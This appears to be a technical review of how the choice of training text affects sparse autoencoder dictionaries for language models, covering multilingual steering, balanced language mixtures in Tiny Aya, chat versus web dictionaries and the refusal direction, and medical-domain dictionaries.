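The paper's main text describes the gains on Llama as smaller, but a figure caption in the appendix describes those on Gemma as smaller. In the table, gains over the English-only dictionaries are larger on Llama for translation quality, but only Gemma gains in language identification. Gains over the public collections are much larger on Llama, but only because Llama Scope failed almost completely.

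The quality scores are hard to interpret alongside language identification. At layer 19 of Llama, the balanced dictionary produced the intended language in only 24% of cases, yet its SpBLEU was 23.4, higher than at layer 15. Outputs in the wrong language should have lowered the score. The quality scores may cover only some of the outputs. A dictionary that succeeded less often, but on easier sentences, could then score higher, which might explain part of the balanced dictionaries' advantage on Llama.

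The results for summaries are mixed:

| Model and layer | Dictionary | Language identification | ROUGE-L | LaSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 14 | Balanced | 48.3% | 4.2 | 16.6 |
| | English-only | 42.9% | 4.0 | 15.8 |
| | Gemma Scope | 57.7% | 3.8 | 18.5 |
| Llama, layer 13 | Balanced | 66.3% | 3.9 | 24.9 |
| | English-only | 59.3% | 3.7 | 27.5 |
| Llama, layer 15 | Balanced | 30.5% | 2.1 | 30.5 |
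| | English-only | 44.5% | 4.6 | 27.2 |

Balanced training helped slightly on Gemma 2, though Gemma Scope scored higher than both the English-only and balanced dictionaries on language identification and LaSE. On Llama 3.1, which dictionary is better depends on the layer and the metric. With only 108 articles and no margins of error in the tables, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

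The choice of steering strength could also have affected the comparison. After preliminary experiments, the researchers used a strength of 5 for every Llama dictionary and 100 for every Gemma dictionary, but the same strength can have a larger effect with one dictionary than with another. At layer 6 of Gemma, for example, steering with Gemma Scope produced the intended language in 74% of translations, although their quality was poor, while steering with either of the researchers' own dictionaries almost never did. Tuning the strength separately for each dictionary would make the comparison fairer.

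None of the dictionaries offers a practical way to choose a model's output language. Without steering, Llama answered in the language of the prompt 91% of the time, with a COMET score of 83.6. These figures are not directly comparable with the steering results, because steering has to overcome the language of the prompt, but a user who wants an answer in Arabic would do better to write the prompt in that language.

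### English and the rarest languages

The study does not measure whether balanced training makes the autoencoders worse on English. English is the source language in every task, and the researchers never steer towards it. They also report no reconstruction scores for English text and no count of English features gained or lost.

The loss of features could be large for concepts that occur only in English. These become 21 times rarer in the balanced mixture, so by the frequency relation they would need to be 21 times as common in English to have the same chance of getting a feature. Concepts that the model represents the same way in every language should be affected much less. The study tests only 100% and about 5% English, so it cannot show whether temperature sampling would keep more of the English features.

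The published scores also do not establish whether rare languages benefit most. The tables average over all 20 target languages, and the researchers show individual languages only in heat maps of the difference from Llama Scope or Gemma Scope. The 21 languages include Tibetan and Maltese, which should gain a great deal if lack of text is the main problem, but the researchers do not discuss either one separately.

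The averages could hide sizeable differences between languages. At layer 14 of Gemma, balanced training raised the average COMET score by 0.4 points. A gain of about 4 points each in Tibetan and Maltese and none in the other 18 languages would produce that average, but so would a small gain in every language.

Tibetan in particular may benefit less from balanced training. If the model writes poor Tibetan, a better dictionary cannot make its translations fluent. An equal share of tokens may also contain less Tibetan text, because tokenisers tend to split words in less common scripts into more pieces. Comparing each language's reconstruction scores between the two sets of dictionaries would measure the effect of balanced training more directly than steering can.

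### Separability and the failure of Llama Scope

The researchers explain Llama Scope's failure with a measure they call separability. They calculate the correlation between every pair of language vectors and arrange the results in a matrix. They then find its first principal component, the single pattern that accounts for the most variance. Separability is one minus that component's share:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

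The matrix's eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ give the variance along each component, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest. Separability would be about 0.95 if all 21 languages were equally distinct from one another, and 0 if all the language vectors lay along one line.

The researchers interpret the first component as structure that all the languages share. They expect steering to work best where separability is about 0.5, because the model then has access to both shared and language-specific information. When separability is measured on the models' own activations, this rule selects layers 14 and 23 in Gemma and layer 15 in Llama. The rule can be applied before training any dictionaries, so researchers would not have to try every layer.

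The interpretation has a mathematical problem because the language vectors cannot all point in the same direction. Each vector is a difference from the other languages, so with suitable positive weights they add up to zero. A large first component must mean that the languages lie on opposite sides of one axis, which might divide Latin from non-Latin scripts. With only two languages, the vectors would be exact opposites and separability would be 0, however easy the languages were to tell apart. The measure may still help predict failure, since steering consistently failed in the experiments when separability approached zero.

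Llama Scope had lower separability than the model's own activations at every layer and never clearly reached 0.5. Steering with it produced the intended language in at most 2.4% of translations and in none of the summaries. The researchers suggest that both the mostly English training text and the dictionaries' design contributed.

Llama Scope's failure is poor evidence about the language mixture. Its training text cannot be the whole explanation, because the English-only dictionaries were trained on English Wikipedia alone and still produced the intended language in about 61% of translations at layer 15, compared with 0.1% for Llama Scope. Llama Scope's SpBLEU of practically zero also suggests that its output broke down rather than staying in the language of the prompt. A steering strength unsuited to the scale of its features could have that effect.

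### What public dictionaries were trained on

Developers of public dictionaries usually name the corpus they used, but it is harder to find out how much of each language it contained. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) kept the proportions of SlimPajama's subsets, including GitHub code, when they trained the 256 dictionaries in *Llama Scope*. The subsets divide the text by source rather than by language, so the share of each language is unclear.

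Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope on text with the same distribution as the pretraining data of the first Gemma models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes this text as predominantly English but gives no percentage. DeepMind used 4 billion tokens for the dictionaries with about 16,000 features, over 30 times as many as the Saarland and DFKI researchers used for theirs. Despite the longer training, Gemma Scope did worse than the English-only dictionaries on translation at layer 14, another sign that steering depends on more than the amount of text.

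Lieberum and colleagues also tested coverage more directly, by measuring how much Gemma 2's loss rose on several parts of the Pile when they spliced in the autoencoders' reconstructions. Loss rose least on mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suggest that the shortage of non-English training text is responsible. This is plausible, but Europarl also differs from web text in style and subject. Comparing its English portion with the other languages would help to separate the effect of language from that of style and subject.

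Google has since released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), with dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The Gemma 2 results may not carry over to Gemma 3.

Qwen-Scope may cover more languages, because it draws on the Qwen models' multilingual pretraining data. According to Alibaba Cloud, its developers sampled 0.5 billion tokens. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that the data for Qwen3 spans 119 languages and dialects and includes code, but the statement does not give the share of each. If the sampling was proportional, a language with 0.1% of the data would have supplied only 500,000 tokens, less than a tenth of what each language contributed in the 21-language experiment.

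Other collections were trained on narrower or more even mixtures. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained transcoders on 10 billion tokens from RedPajama v2, which consists mainly of text in five European languages. Transcoders resemble SAEs but predict the output of one part of a layer from its input. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* was trained only on code, with 110 million tokens for each of the model's 64 layers. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* describes a dictionary trained on a balanced mixture of 61 languages.

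## Tiny Aya: one balanced dictionary for 61 languages

Tiny Aya is a small language model that Cohere Labs designed for many languages from the start. In *Tiny Aya*, Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) describe a model with 3.35 billion parameters and 36 layers, trained on 6 trillion tokens of code and text in 70 languages. They adjusted the weight of languages with little text according to language family and script. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) still found that the model's ability was strongly skewed towards the languages with the most text, with weaker results for those with moderate or small amounts.

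Farseen Shaikh, an independent researcher, and two teammates trained a sparse autoencoder on each of four versions of Tiny Aya as part of a Cohere Labs open-science programme. Global is the general version, Fire is for South Asia, Earth is for Africa and West Asia, and Water is for the Asia-Pacific region and Europe. Each dictionary has 16,384 features at layer 28. They trained the dictionaries on a balanced mixture of 61 languages from CulturaX, a multilingual web corpus.

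Explained variance is between 0.943 and 0.950, and at most 0.1% of features are dead. These averages are good, but the team gives no scores by language, so the result for a single language could still be poor. The team also doesn't report how well Tiny Aya predicts text when the reconstructions replace its activations.

The dictionaries use more features per token than they were trained to use. The team trained them with BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens, here an average of 64 per token. The team then converted the dictionaries to JumpReLU, whose looser thresholds raised L0, the average number of active features per token, to between 140 and 154. The explained variance of about 0.95 applies to the converted dictionaries.

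### Shared, script-specific and language-specific features

To sort the features, the team ran the dictionaries on about 1,000 FLORES-200 sentences in each of the 61 languages and recorded where each feature was active. The table gives the results for the Global version.

| Category | Rule | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Activity spread widely across scripts | 12,504 | 76% |
| Script-specific | At least 50% of activity in one script | 975 | 6% |
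| Language-specific | At least 60% of activity in one language | 226 | 1.4% |
| Mixed | None of the above | 2,640 | 16% |

One shared feature responds to ordinal numbers in six scripts. Language-specific features include one for the Javanese relative pronoun "sing", one for German pronouns and particles such as "sie" and "zu", and one for Nepali verb endings. The team checked these examples by hand because its automatic labels were often wrong. For instance, a feature labelled as Japanese politeness activated most strongly on a Tamil token.

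The percentages depend on the classification rules, and the team did not test other thresholds. The split between script-specific and language-specific features is especially uncertain. A feature that activates on nearly all Thai text counts as script-specific, even though Thai is the only one of the 61 languages that uses Thai script. The language-specific count may therefore leave out many features for languages that share their script with no other language in the set.

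The high L0 probably increases the number of shared features. With looser thresholds, a feature that responds strongly in one language can also be weakly active in many others, and the sorting counts weak and strong activations alike. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect in their dictionaries in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. Counting all activations made features look more multilingual than counting only the 100 text sequences on which each feature was most active. The Tiny Aya team trusts the finding that shared features dominate, but not the exact figure of 76%.

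Dictionary width also limits the number of language-specific features. Each language supplies 1/61 of the training text. If the frequency relation found in Claude 3 Sonnet holds for Tiny Aya, a concept found in only one language would need to occur about once per 270 tokens of that language to have a 50% chance of having its own feature. German particles and the Javanese relative pronoun could be that common, but few words are. A wider dictionary might contain many more language-specific features for the same model.

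Researchers have also found few such features in other models. *LangFIR* (2026) searched the Llama Scope dictionaries for features that are consistently active in one language and typically found fewer than five per language, with the fewest for English. That search would miss features for individual words or endings, so its counts are not directly comparable with Tiny Aya's.

### Unequal use of the dictionary

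The number of active features per token, which the team calls activation density, varies widely between languages even though every language contributed equally to the training text.

| Language | Active features per token |
|---|---|
| Irish | 645 |
| Welsh | 398 |
| Malagasy, Yoruba | 218 |
| Maltese, Polish | 215 |
| English | 143 |
| Nepali | 105 |
| Hindi | 103 |
| Marathi | 101 |
| Gujarati | 90 |

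A balanced mixture equalises the amount of text in each language, but not how much each language uses the dictionary. In a sample with equal numbers of tokens from 61 languages and an average of 140 active features per token, Irish would account for about 7.6% of all activations and Gujarati for about 1%, compared with an equal share of 1.6%. Even without Irish and Welsh, which are extreme cases, the average number of active features per token differs between languages by a factor of up to 2.4.

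The differences distorted the team's first count of language-specific features. Irish text activates so many features that it often accounts for most of a feature's activity, even when the feature isn't specific to Irish. Of the 941 features that the 60% rule classed as language-specific, 752 (80%) were assigned to Irish.

The team corrected for this by giving each language an equal firing budget. In its simplest form, the correction divides a feature's activity in a language by the total activity of all features in that language. If feature $i$ activates $n_{i,l}$ times in language $l$, and all features together activate $T_l$ times, the corrected share is

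$$s_{i,l} = \frac{n_{i,l}/T_l}{\sum_k n_{i,k}/T_k}$$

Suppose Irish and English are the only languages, and a feature is active on 6% of Irish tokens and 2% of English tokens. Irish has 75% of the raw activity, so the feature would count as Irish. Dividing each rate by its language's density (645 for Irish, 143 for English) lowers the Irish share to 40%, which is below the 60% threshold.

The correction reduced the number of language-specific features from 941 to 226. Irish still has 93 of these (41%), and Irish and Welsh together have 52%. Forty of the 61 languages have one or none. The team therefore advises against relying on the counts for individual languages.

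The correction can also go too far. If the second language in the example were Gujarati, with a density of 90, its corrected share would be 70%, and the feature would count as Gujarati although it is active three times as often in Irish. Dividing by density treats the extra Irish activity as noise, but some of it may come from features that represent something about Irish.

Other methods may have the same problem as the uncorrected count. The team compares its correction to LAPE, a measure of how unevenly activity is spread across languages. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies LAPE to sparse autoencoders by calculating how often each feature activates in each language and rescaling these rates before comparing them. Using rates keeps a language from dominating simply because it has more text in the sample. But a language that activates more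 features per token will still tend to have higher rates.

It is unclear why the densities differ. The team doubts that tokenisation is the main reason. If it were, they expected density to rise with how finely the tokeniser splits a language, but the correlation is weakly negative (−0.16). However, tokenisation could also produce a negative correlation, because short tokens might activate fewer features if each one carries less information. The team's per-character figures imply that a Gujarati token averages about 1.2 characters and an Irish token 2.9. Per character, Gujarati has about 74 active features, compared with about 30 for a typical European language, so it is no longer at the bottom. Irish remains far ahead with 223.

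The dictionary might also reconstruct Irish from many weak features and English from a few strong ones. Measuring explained variance for each language would help to test this. If the dictionary needs 645 features for Irish and 143 for English to reach the same explained variance, it represents Irish less efficiently.

A high density does not imply that the model is better or worse in a language. In a small test with 30 Thai outputs, Thai feature activity had almost no correlation with quality (0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.41). The features showed that the model was writing Thai, but not whether the text was true. One fluent answer described Ayutthaya, Thailand's former capital, as an Indian television actress.

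### Missing languages and regional versions

The dictionaries' training text contained no Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa or Zulu, which are six of the ten African languages that Salamanca and colleagues list for Tiny Aya. It included only the other four, Amharic, Malagasy, Swahili and Yoruba. The dictionaries may still reconstruct part of the missing languages with shared features, or with features learned from related languages such as Swahili. But they could not learn features specific to the six missing languages, so we cannot use them to tell whether the model has such features or how well a balanced mixture works for these languages.

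The gap matters most for Earth, the version for Africa and West Asia. The team wanted to know whether adapting a model to a region creates new features or changes how the model uses existing ones. If it creates new features, Earth might have more of them for African languages, but the team could not check this for most of those languages.

The four versions have very similar numbers of features in each category. Language-specific features range from 197 in Earth to 233 in Fire, and shared features make up 76% to 79%. Global seemed to have far more specialised features than the others before the density correction, but this difference disappeared afterwards.

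The similarity is consistent with adaptation mainly redistributing existing features. The team cautions that it proves little, since the four dictionaries come from separate training runs and their features do not correspond to one another. Two versions could each have about 200 language-specific features without sharing any. The team also trained only one dictionary per version, so it is unknown how much the counts would vary between runs on the same model.

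The way Cohere Labs made the regional versions is another reason to expect similar results. According to Salamanca and colleagues, Cohere Labs fine-tuned models on regional mixtures, all of which included English and code, and then merged each model with the global one. To test whether the results are similar, the Tiny Aya team plans to train a crosscoder, a single dictionary that reconstructs the activations of several models at once.

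### Grammatical features in Llama 3 and Aya 23

Experiments that test what features do, as well as where they are active, give better evidence of sharing. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 8B, whose training data is over 90% English, with Aya 23 8B, which Cohere built for 23 languages. They trained a dictionary for the middle layer of each model on 250 million tokens from the Pile, which is mostly English.

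For each language and grammatical concept, such as plural number or past tense, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the model's activations. They then compared the 32 features that most influenced each classifier across languages. Two languages shared up to about 21 of these features, or 50% of the distinct features in their two sets combined. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

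The researchers also measured how removing features affected the classifiers. In Llama 3, removing every influential feature shared by at least two languages reduced average accuracy to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the quarter shared by the most languages reduced it to 64%, so these features accounted for most of the drop. In another test, with English, French, German and Turkish, changing the activation of a single widely shared feature often changed the tense, number or gender in a translation.

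The choice of training text may have increased the overlap. A dictionary trained mostly on English is unlikely to have a feature for, say, a Turkish plural form, so the classifier for Turkish would have to rely on features that also occur in English. A balanced dictionary might contain more features specific to Turkish and show less overlap.

These dictionaries nevertheless worked fairly well outside English. Relative to zeroing the activations, splicing in the reconstructions preserved 93% of Llama 3's predictive ability in English and French, 92% in Indonesian, 85% in Turkish and 81% in Chinese. Shared features could explain the high scores outside English, although the Pile also contains some text in other languages. A balanced mixture has more room to improve the lower scores for Turkish and Chinese.

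Anthropic also found shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When its researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time. Sharing across languages increased with model size, so dictionaries for larger models may need fewer duplicate features.

### The language model's own mixture

If a mostly English model had learned each language separately, a balanced dictionary for it might contain few features shared across languages. Harrasse and colleagues tested this by training small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other four languages split the rest equally. Another model was trained without English. The main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters.

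For each one, the researchers trained cross-layer transcoders, which use the input to one layer to predict part of the output of that layer and later ones. They sampled the activations equally from all languages, so differences between the results should come from the models rather than from the dictionaries' mixture. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

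$$H = -\frac{1}{\log L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p_l \log p_l$$

Here $L$ is the number of languages and $p_l$ is the share of the feature's active sequences that are in language $l$. The score is 0 for a feature active in only one language and 1 for one equally active in all of them.

In all the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. Even the model without English had this pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. Shared features evidently need neither a balanced model nor a dominant language to form. The overlap that Brinkmann and colleagues measured was also similar in Llama 3 and Aya 23, despite their very different training data.

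The pattern may not hold in every model. It was absent in models with only four layers, and *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* found that shared features dominate the early layers of Gemma 2 2B. The Tiny Aya dictionaries cover only layer 28 of 36. If the model resembles the 12-layer ones, sharing may have begun to decline by that layer, and a dictionary for a middle layer could have more shared features.

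Harrasse and colleagues also report that the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77% to 84% as the English share grew from 20% to 90%. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper counts a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could therefore belong to two languages only if those sequences were split evenly between them.

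The model's training mixture had a clearer effect on individual concepts. When asked for the opposite of "men" in Arabic, the model trained on 90% English did not activate a group of features related to men and women, and answered incorrectly. The group was active in the model trained on 50% English. Adding the missing features to the first model's activations corrected its answer. A dictionary may therefore show little activity for a concept in some language because the model itself does not use the concept there, and adding more text in that language to the dictionary's training mixture would not solve that.

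### The case for one joint dictionary

If languages share most of their features, one joint dictionary needs far fewer features than separate dictionaries do in total. If the 12,504 shared features in Tiny Aya's Global dictionary all represent concepts that occur in every language, 61 separate dictionaries would need up to about 760,000 features to cover the same concepts.

A joint dictionary can also learn a shared feature from text in any language, which helps languages with little text of their own. Researchers can use the same feature to monitor a concept in Thai and German without first matching features across two dictionaries. But concepts specific to one language compete with those of the other 60 for the remaining features.

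However, training can favour a shared feature even when the model represents a concept by different directions in different languages, so the number of shared features in a joint dictionary does not prove that the model shares its concepts. Suppose a model represents a concept by one direction in French and another in Hindi, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. A single feature pointing halfway between them would capture 90% of the squared length of each, and splitting it into two features would capture only the remaining 10%. Using the extra feature for a new, equally strong concept would reduce the loss more if that concept were more than a tenth as frequent as the first one in both languages combined, so the dictionary would keep one shared feature for the two directions.

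Crosscoders have a similar bias. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that training on two models with a common loss favours features that help reconstruct both. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a sparsity penalty on activation strengths can make shared features look specific to one model. Feature splitting could similarly hide features that languages share in an ordinary dictionary.

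The test text may also add to the count. FLORES-200 contains the same sentences in every language, with the same names and often the same technical terms in Latin script. A feature for such a term would be active in many languages without representing anything about their vocabulary or grammar.

A joint dictionary can also reconstruct several languages well without having useful features for them. *ChronoLens* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026) studied how parliamentary language changed over time in English, German, Italian, Polish and Turkish. It compared a dictionary trained on pooled text from all five languages with a crosscoder that had separate input and output weights for each language but a common set of features. The pooled dictionary left 7% of the variance unexplained and the crosscoder 4%. The study then compared changes in the features with direct measurements of changes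 in the language, such as the use of tenses and subordinate clauses. The correlation was 0.72 for the crosscoder and 0.28 for the pooled dictionary, which was about the same as for the models' original activations.

This suggests that letting each language have its own direction for a common feature can help. But Bhatia and colleagues matched sentences by length rather than meaning, so a common feature in their crosscoder may not represent the same concept in every language. A more direct test of whether it does would be to check that the feature activates on both a word and its translations, or to remove the feature and measure the effect in each language.

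## Separate dictionaries for chat, medical text and code

A joint dictionary divides its features among everything in its training text, while a separate dictionary can use all of its features for one language or domain. The clearest tests of separate dictionaries compare domains rather than languages, with chat tested against web text and medical exam questions against general text.

### Chat and web text

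Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran the most controlled test, described in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They found that a dictionary trained on the Pile had no clear feature for refusing harmful requests, so they trained a second dictionary on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between users and various chat models.

Both are ReLU dictionaries for the same layer, about halfway through the model. Each has 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, and all other settings were identical. The researchers formatted each web document as if a user had sent it, so both datasets contained the model's formatting markers.

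| Test text | Dictionary | Explained variance | L0 | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 81.2% | 57 | 0.390 |
| | Web | 75.4% | 75 | 0.502 |
| Web | Chat | 74.2% | 71 | 0.616 |
| | Web | 80.8% | 63 | 0.280 |

Each dictionary explained more variance than the other on its own kind of text, by about 6 percentage points on chat and 7 on web text, and used fewer active features. On chat, the web dictionary raised the model's loss by 29% more than the chat dictionary did, while on web text the chat dictionary raised it by 2.2 times as much as the web dictionary did. The relative gap may be larger on web text because web text covers more subjects that are rare in chat than the other way round. The test used only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens for each kind of text.

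The experiment did not include a single larger dictionary for both kinds of text. Together, the two dictionaries have 65,536 features and explain about 81% of the variance if each is used only on its own kind of text. A single dictionary of that width, trained on a mixture, might do as well, and researchers would not have to choose a dictionary for each text.

### Reconstructing the refusal direction

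The two dictionaries differed much more on refusal, the concept that had prompted the experiment. Earlier work had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the activations. Kissane and colleagues calculated this direction, $r$, from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They subtracted the average activation at the end of the harmless instructions from the average at the end of the harmful ones.

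They then measured how many features each dictionary needs to represent it. They ranked the features by how much their average activation differed between harmful and harmless instructions, took the top $k$ and chose the weights $\beta_i$ that made the following error as small as possible:

$$\left\| r - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i d_i \right\|^2$$

One feature from the chat dictionary gave a smaller error than 32 features from the web dictionary, so a researcher could understand much more of the direction by reading a single feature.

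The chat dictionary's features were also easier to interpret. Its two most important features for harmful requests activate on the formatting markers just before a refusal, and one of them often does so after sexual content. The web dictionary's top two activate on markers at the end of an assistant's answer and on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web dictionary's closest match to the refusal direction is a broader feature for harm, which often activates on words such as "bomb" or "terrorists".

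Kissane and colleagues attribute this to frequency. Text about harm is fairly common in the Pile, but harmful instructions are rare, so a dictionary with about 33,000 features is unlikely to learn a feature for them. This fits the relation between frequency and coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet. The explanation also implies that a much wider web dictionary might learn the missing feature, but the researchers did not test this.

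Whether the training data includes chat text seems to matter more than how much it includes. A dictionary trained only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web dictionary, which was trained on four times as much text.

Refusal is a favourable case for a chat dictionary because it hardly occurs outside conversations. The researchers also measured it at the formatting markers that follow an instruction. The web dictionary's training text had the same markers, but they followed ordinary documents rather than requests. The gap between the two dictionaries would probably be smaller for a concept that is equally common in chat and on the web. The researchers trained only one dictionary per dataset for this model, so it is unclear how much the result would vary between runs.

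### Text or model version

A chat model is usually fine-tuned from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. A dictionary can therefore miss chat concepts either because its training text contains no chat or because its activations come from the base model. To test these explanations separately, Kissane and colleagues trained two more dictionaries on the base version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, using the same two sets of text.

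The base-model dictionary trained on chat reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model dictionary trained on web text, so for this concept the choice of text mattered more than the model version. McGrath (2024) similarly reports in *Understanding and steering Llama 3* that the interpretability company Goodfire tried several combinations of datasets for Llama 3 8B and got its best results from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

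Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results for general dictionaries in *Feature Drift*. They trained TopK dictionaries with 65,536 features on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, using the base versions of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They then tested the dictionaries on chat text, with both the base and chat versions of each model.

Switching from web to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. Dictionaries trained on the chat models and chat text did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite using a quarter as much training text. If these figures are percentage points, the increase from switching text is close to the 6 points in the Qwen1.5 experiment.

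The Qwen2.5 dictionaries lost hardly anything. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the conversations in the base models' training data. That could explain why the base and chat versions have similar activations, but it less obviously explains the good results on chat text, because the dictionaries for all three families were trained on the same web corpus.

The paper argues that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate rather than creating new ones. To test this, the researchers looked at the 13 to 17% of tokens on which the base and chat versions of a model differed most. On these tokens, the general dictionary's squared error on the chat activations was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two versions' activations, so it had captured part of what was new in the chat model. The two versions shared only 10 to 50% of their active features.

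Despite its good average reconstruction, the general dictionary had no clear refusal feature. In Gemma 2 2B, its eight most relevant features left 91% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained, and 64 features still left 74%. A general dictionary may therefore be good enough for broad questions about a chat model but poor for monitoring a specific concept such as refusal.

### Medical exam questions

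Medical exam questions are a much narrower kind of text than chat. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU dictionaries on about 195,000 question-and-answer examples (roughly 50 million tokens), 94% of which came from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions.

They trained the dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For the larger model, widths ranged from $2^{14}$ (about 16,000) to $2^{20}$ (about 1 million) features. They raised the target L0 with the width, from 20 to about 650.

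On medical text, the dictionaries explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's at every L0 and better preserved the model's predictions. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope's 16,000-feature dictionaries on about 80 times as many tokens.

This comparison is useful to a researcher studying how Gemma 2 answers medical exam questions, because a small training run produced a better dictionary than Gemma Scope, the one they could download. It is less useful as evidence for the paper's broader claim that narrow training makes better dictionaries. Gemma Scope was trained on general text, so it was at a disadvantage on medical text, just as the chat dictionary was on web text.

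The test also favoured the medical dictionaries in other ways. The team put every question, its options, the answer and any explanation into a uniform format, which the medical dictionaries could learn, unlike Gemma Scope. The paper also doesn't mention a held-out test set. Training made only about one pass over the text, which limits memorisation, but exam questions often resemble one another.

A fairer baseline would be a general dictionary with the same width, L0, training settings and number of tokens as the medical one. Testing both on hospital notes or medical articles would show whether the advantage extends beyond exam questions. Raising the medical share of a general mixture could also show how much of the gain is possible without giving up other subjects.

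O'Neill and colleagues did not test their dictionaries on general text. The dictionaries would probably lose more there than the 7 points that the chat dictionary lost on web text, because exam questions cover far fewer subjects than chat. This would matter to someone monitoring a medical chatbot, whose users also ask about appointments, insurance and their families.

### The error that remains

The medical study also examined what the dictionaries fail to reconstruct. If the error still contains features that the dictionary could have learned, a linear function of the original activation may be able to predict it. O'Neill and colleagues therefore fitted a matrix $B$ and a constant vector $a$ such that

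$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx + a$$

The more predictable a dictionary's error is, the more linear structure the dictionary has missed. The medical dictionaries' error was smaller and harder to predict than Gemma Scope's. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the medical dictionaries captured most of the linear structure in the medical text.

However, the result may partly be another consequence of better reconstruction. A dictionary that always outputs the average activation has the error $x - \bar{x}$, which a linear function of $x$ predicts perfectly. As a dictionary improves, it removes some of this linearly predictable error. Comparing dictionaries with the same explained variance would be more informative.

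The features give more direct evidence of specialisation. The paper's examples from a medical dictionary include features for taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur. Its examples from Gemma Scope, on the same text, include features for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of "get". Both sets were easy to describe accurately, with scores above 0.9 out of 1, so they differ mainly in what their features represent.

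These are selected examples, and the automatic evaluation covered at most 1,000 features per dictionary. It also excluded any feature with fewer than 250 examples, which may have removed the features for rare diseases, where a specialist dictionary should help most.

The small training set is another reason for caution about individual features. Ghosh and colleagues found that many features were still unstable after 50 million tokens, and they recommend checking whether features reappear before making claims about them. The wider medical dictionaries may be particularly unstable. The widest has eight times as many features as Koriagin and colleagues' 128,000-feature dictionary, but was trained on less than a third of the distinct text that theirs needed. A narrow domain may need less text, but O'Neill and colleagues themselves suggest training on 2 billion medical tokens next.

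### Feature splitting in narrow domains

O'Neill and colleagues attribute feature splitting and absorption to broad training text, and they expected a narrower domain to reduce both. They did not count split or absorbed features in their own dictionaries. They point out that the usual test for absorption, which is based on the first letters of words, is of little use for medical concepts.

Kissane's team, by contrast, guessed in reply to a reader that training only on examples of refusal would make feature splitting worse. Very narrow text contains few concepts, so a dictionary of the same width has features to spare. It may use them for specific combinations of concepts because this reduces the sparsity penalty. For example, a dictionary with features for "child" and "fever" activates both to represent a child with a fever, but it would only have to activate one if it had a feature for the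 combination.

The frequency relation from Claude 3 Sonnet also suggests that training on narrower text should split concepts into more features. Suppose medical text makes up 1% of a general corpus. Training only on medical text makes every purely medical concept 100 times as frequent, which raises its chance of getting a feature as much as making a general dictionary 100 times as wide would. A medical dictionary with 1 million features would then be as detailed about medicine as a general one with 100 million, and wider dictionaries tend to split concepts more, as O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge.

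Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They studied a simple task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary". The sentences vary mainly in the two names and in which name comes first. The researchers trained some dictionaries only on such sentences and others on OpenWebText, a general web corpus.

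The order of the names has two values, so two features should be enough to represent it. The dictionaries trained only on the task tended to learn many more features for such two-valued concepts, and these features often had no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this splitting in small artificial models, which suggests that it isn't specific to GPT-2 or this task. Shi and colleagues' artificial example also supports this, since 1,000 features gave a lower loss than the correct two.

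Changing a name or the order of the names in the model's activations required changing fewer features with the narrow dictionaries than with the general ones, so splitting did not make the narrow dictionaries useless for the task. However, they often learned only the stronger of two relevant concepts, even when the difference in strength was small. Training on relevant text therefore does not guarantee a feature for every relevant concept.

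General dictionaries also show some evidence of fragmentation. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 131,000 features for features that indicate whether the model can answer a question. At layer 20, they found good features for yes/no questions, equations and questions about celebrities, but these were different from the features they had found with a standard set of questions about short passages.

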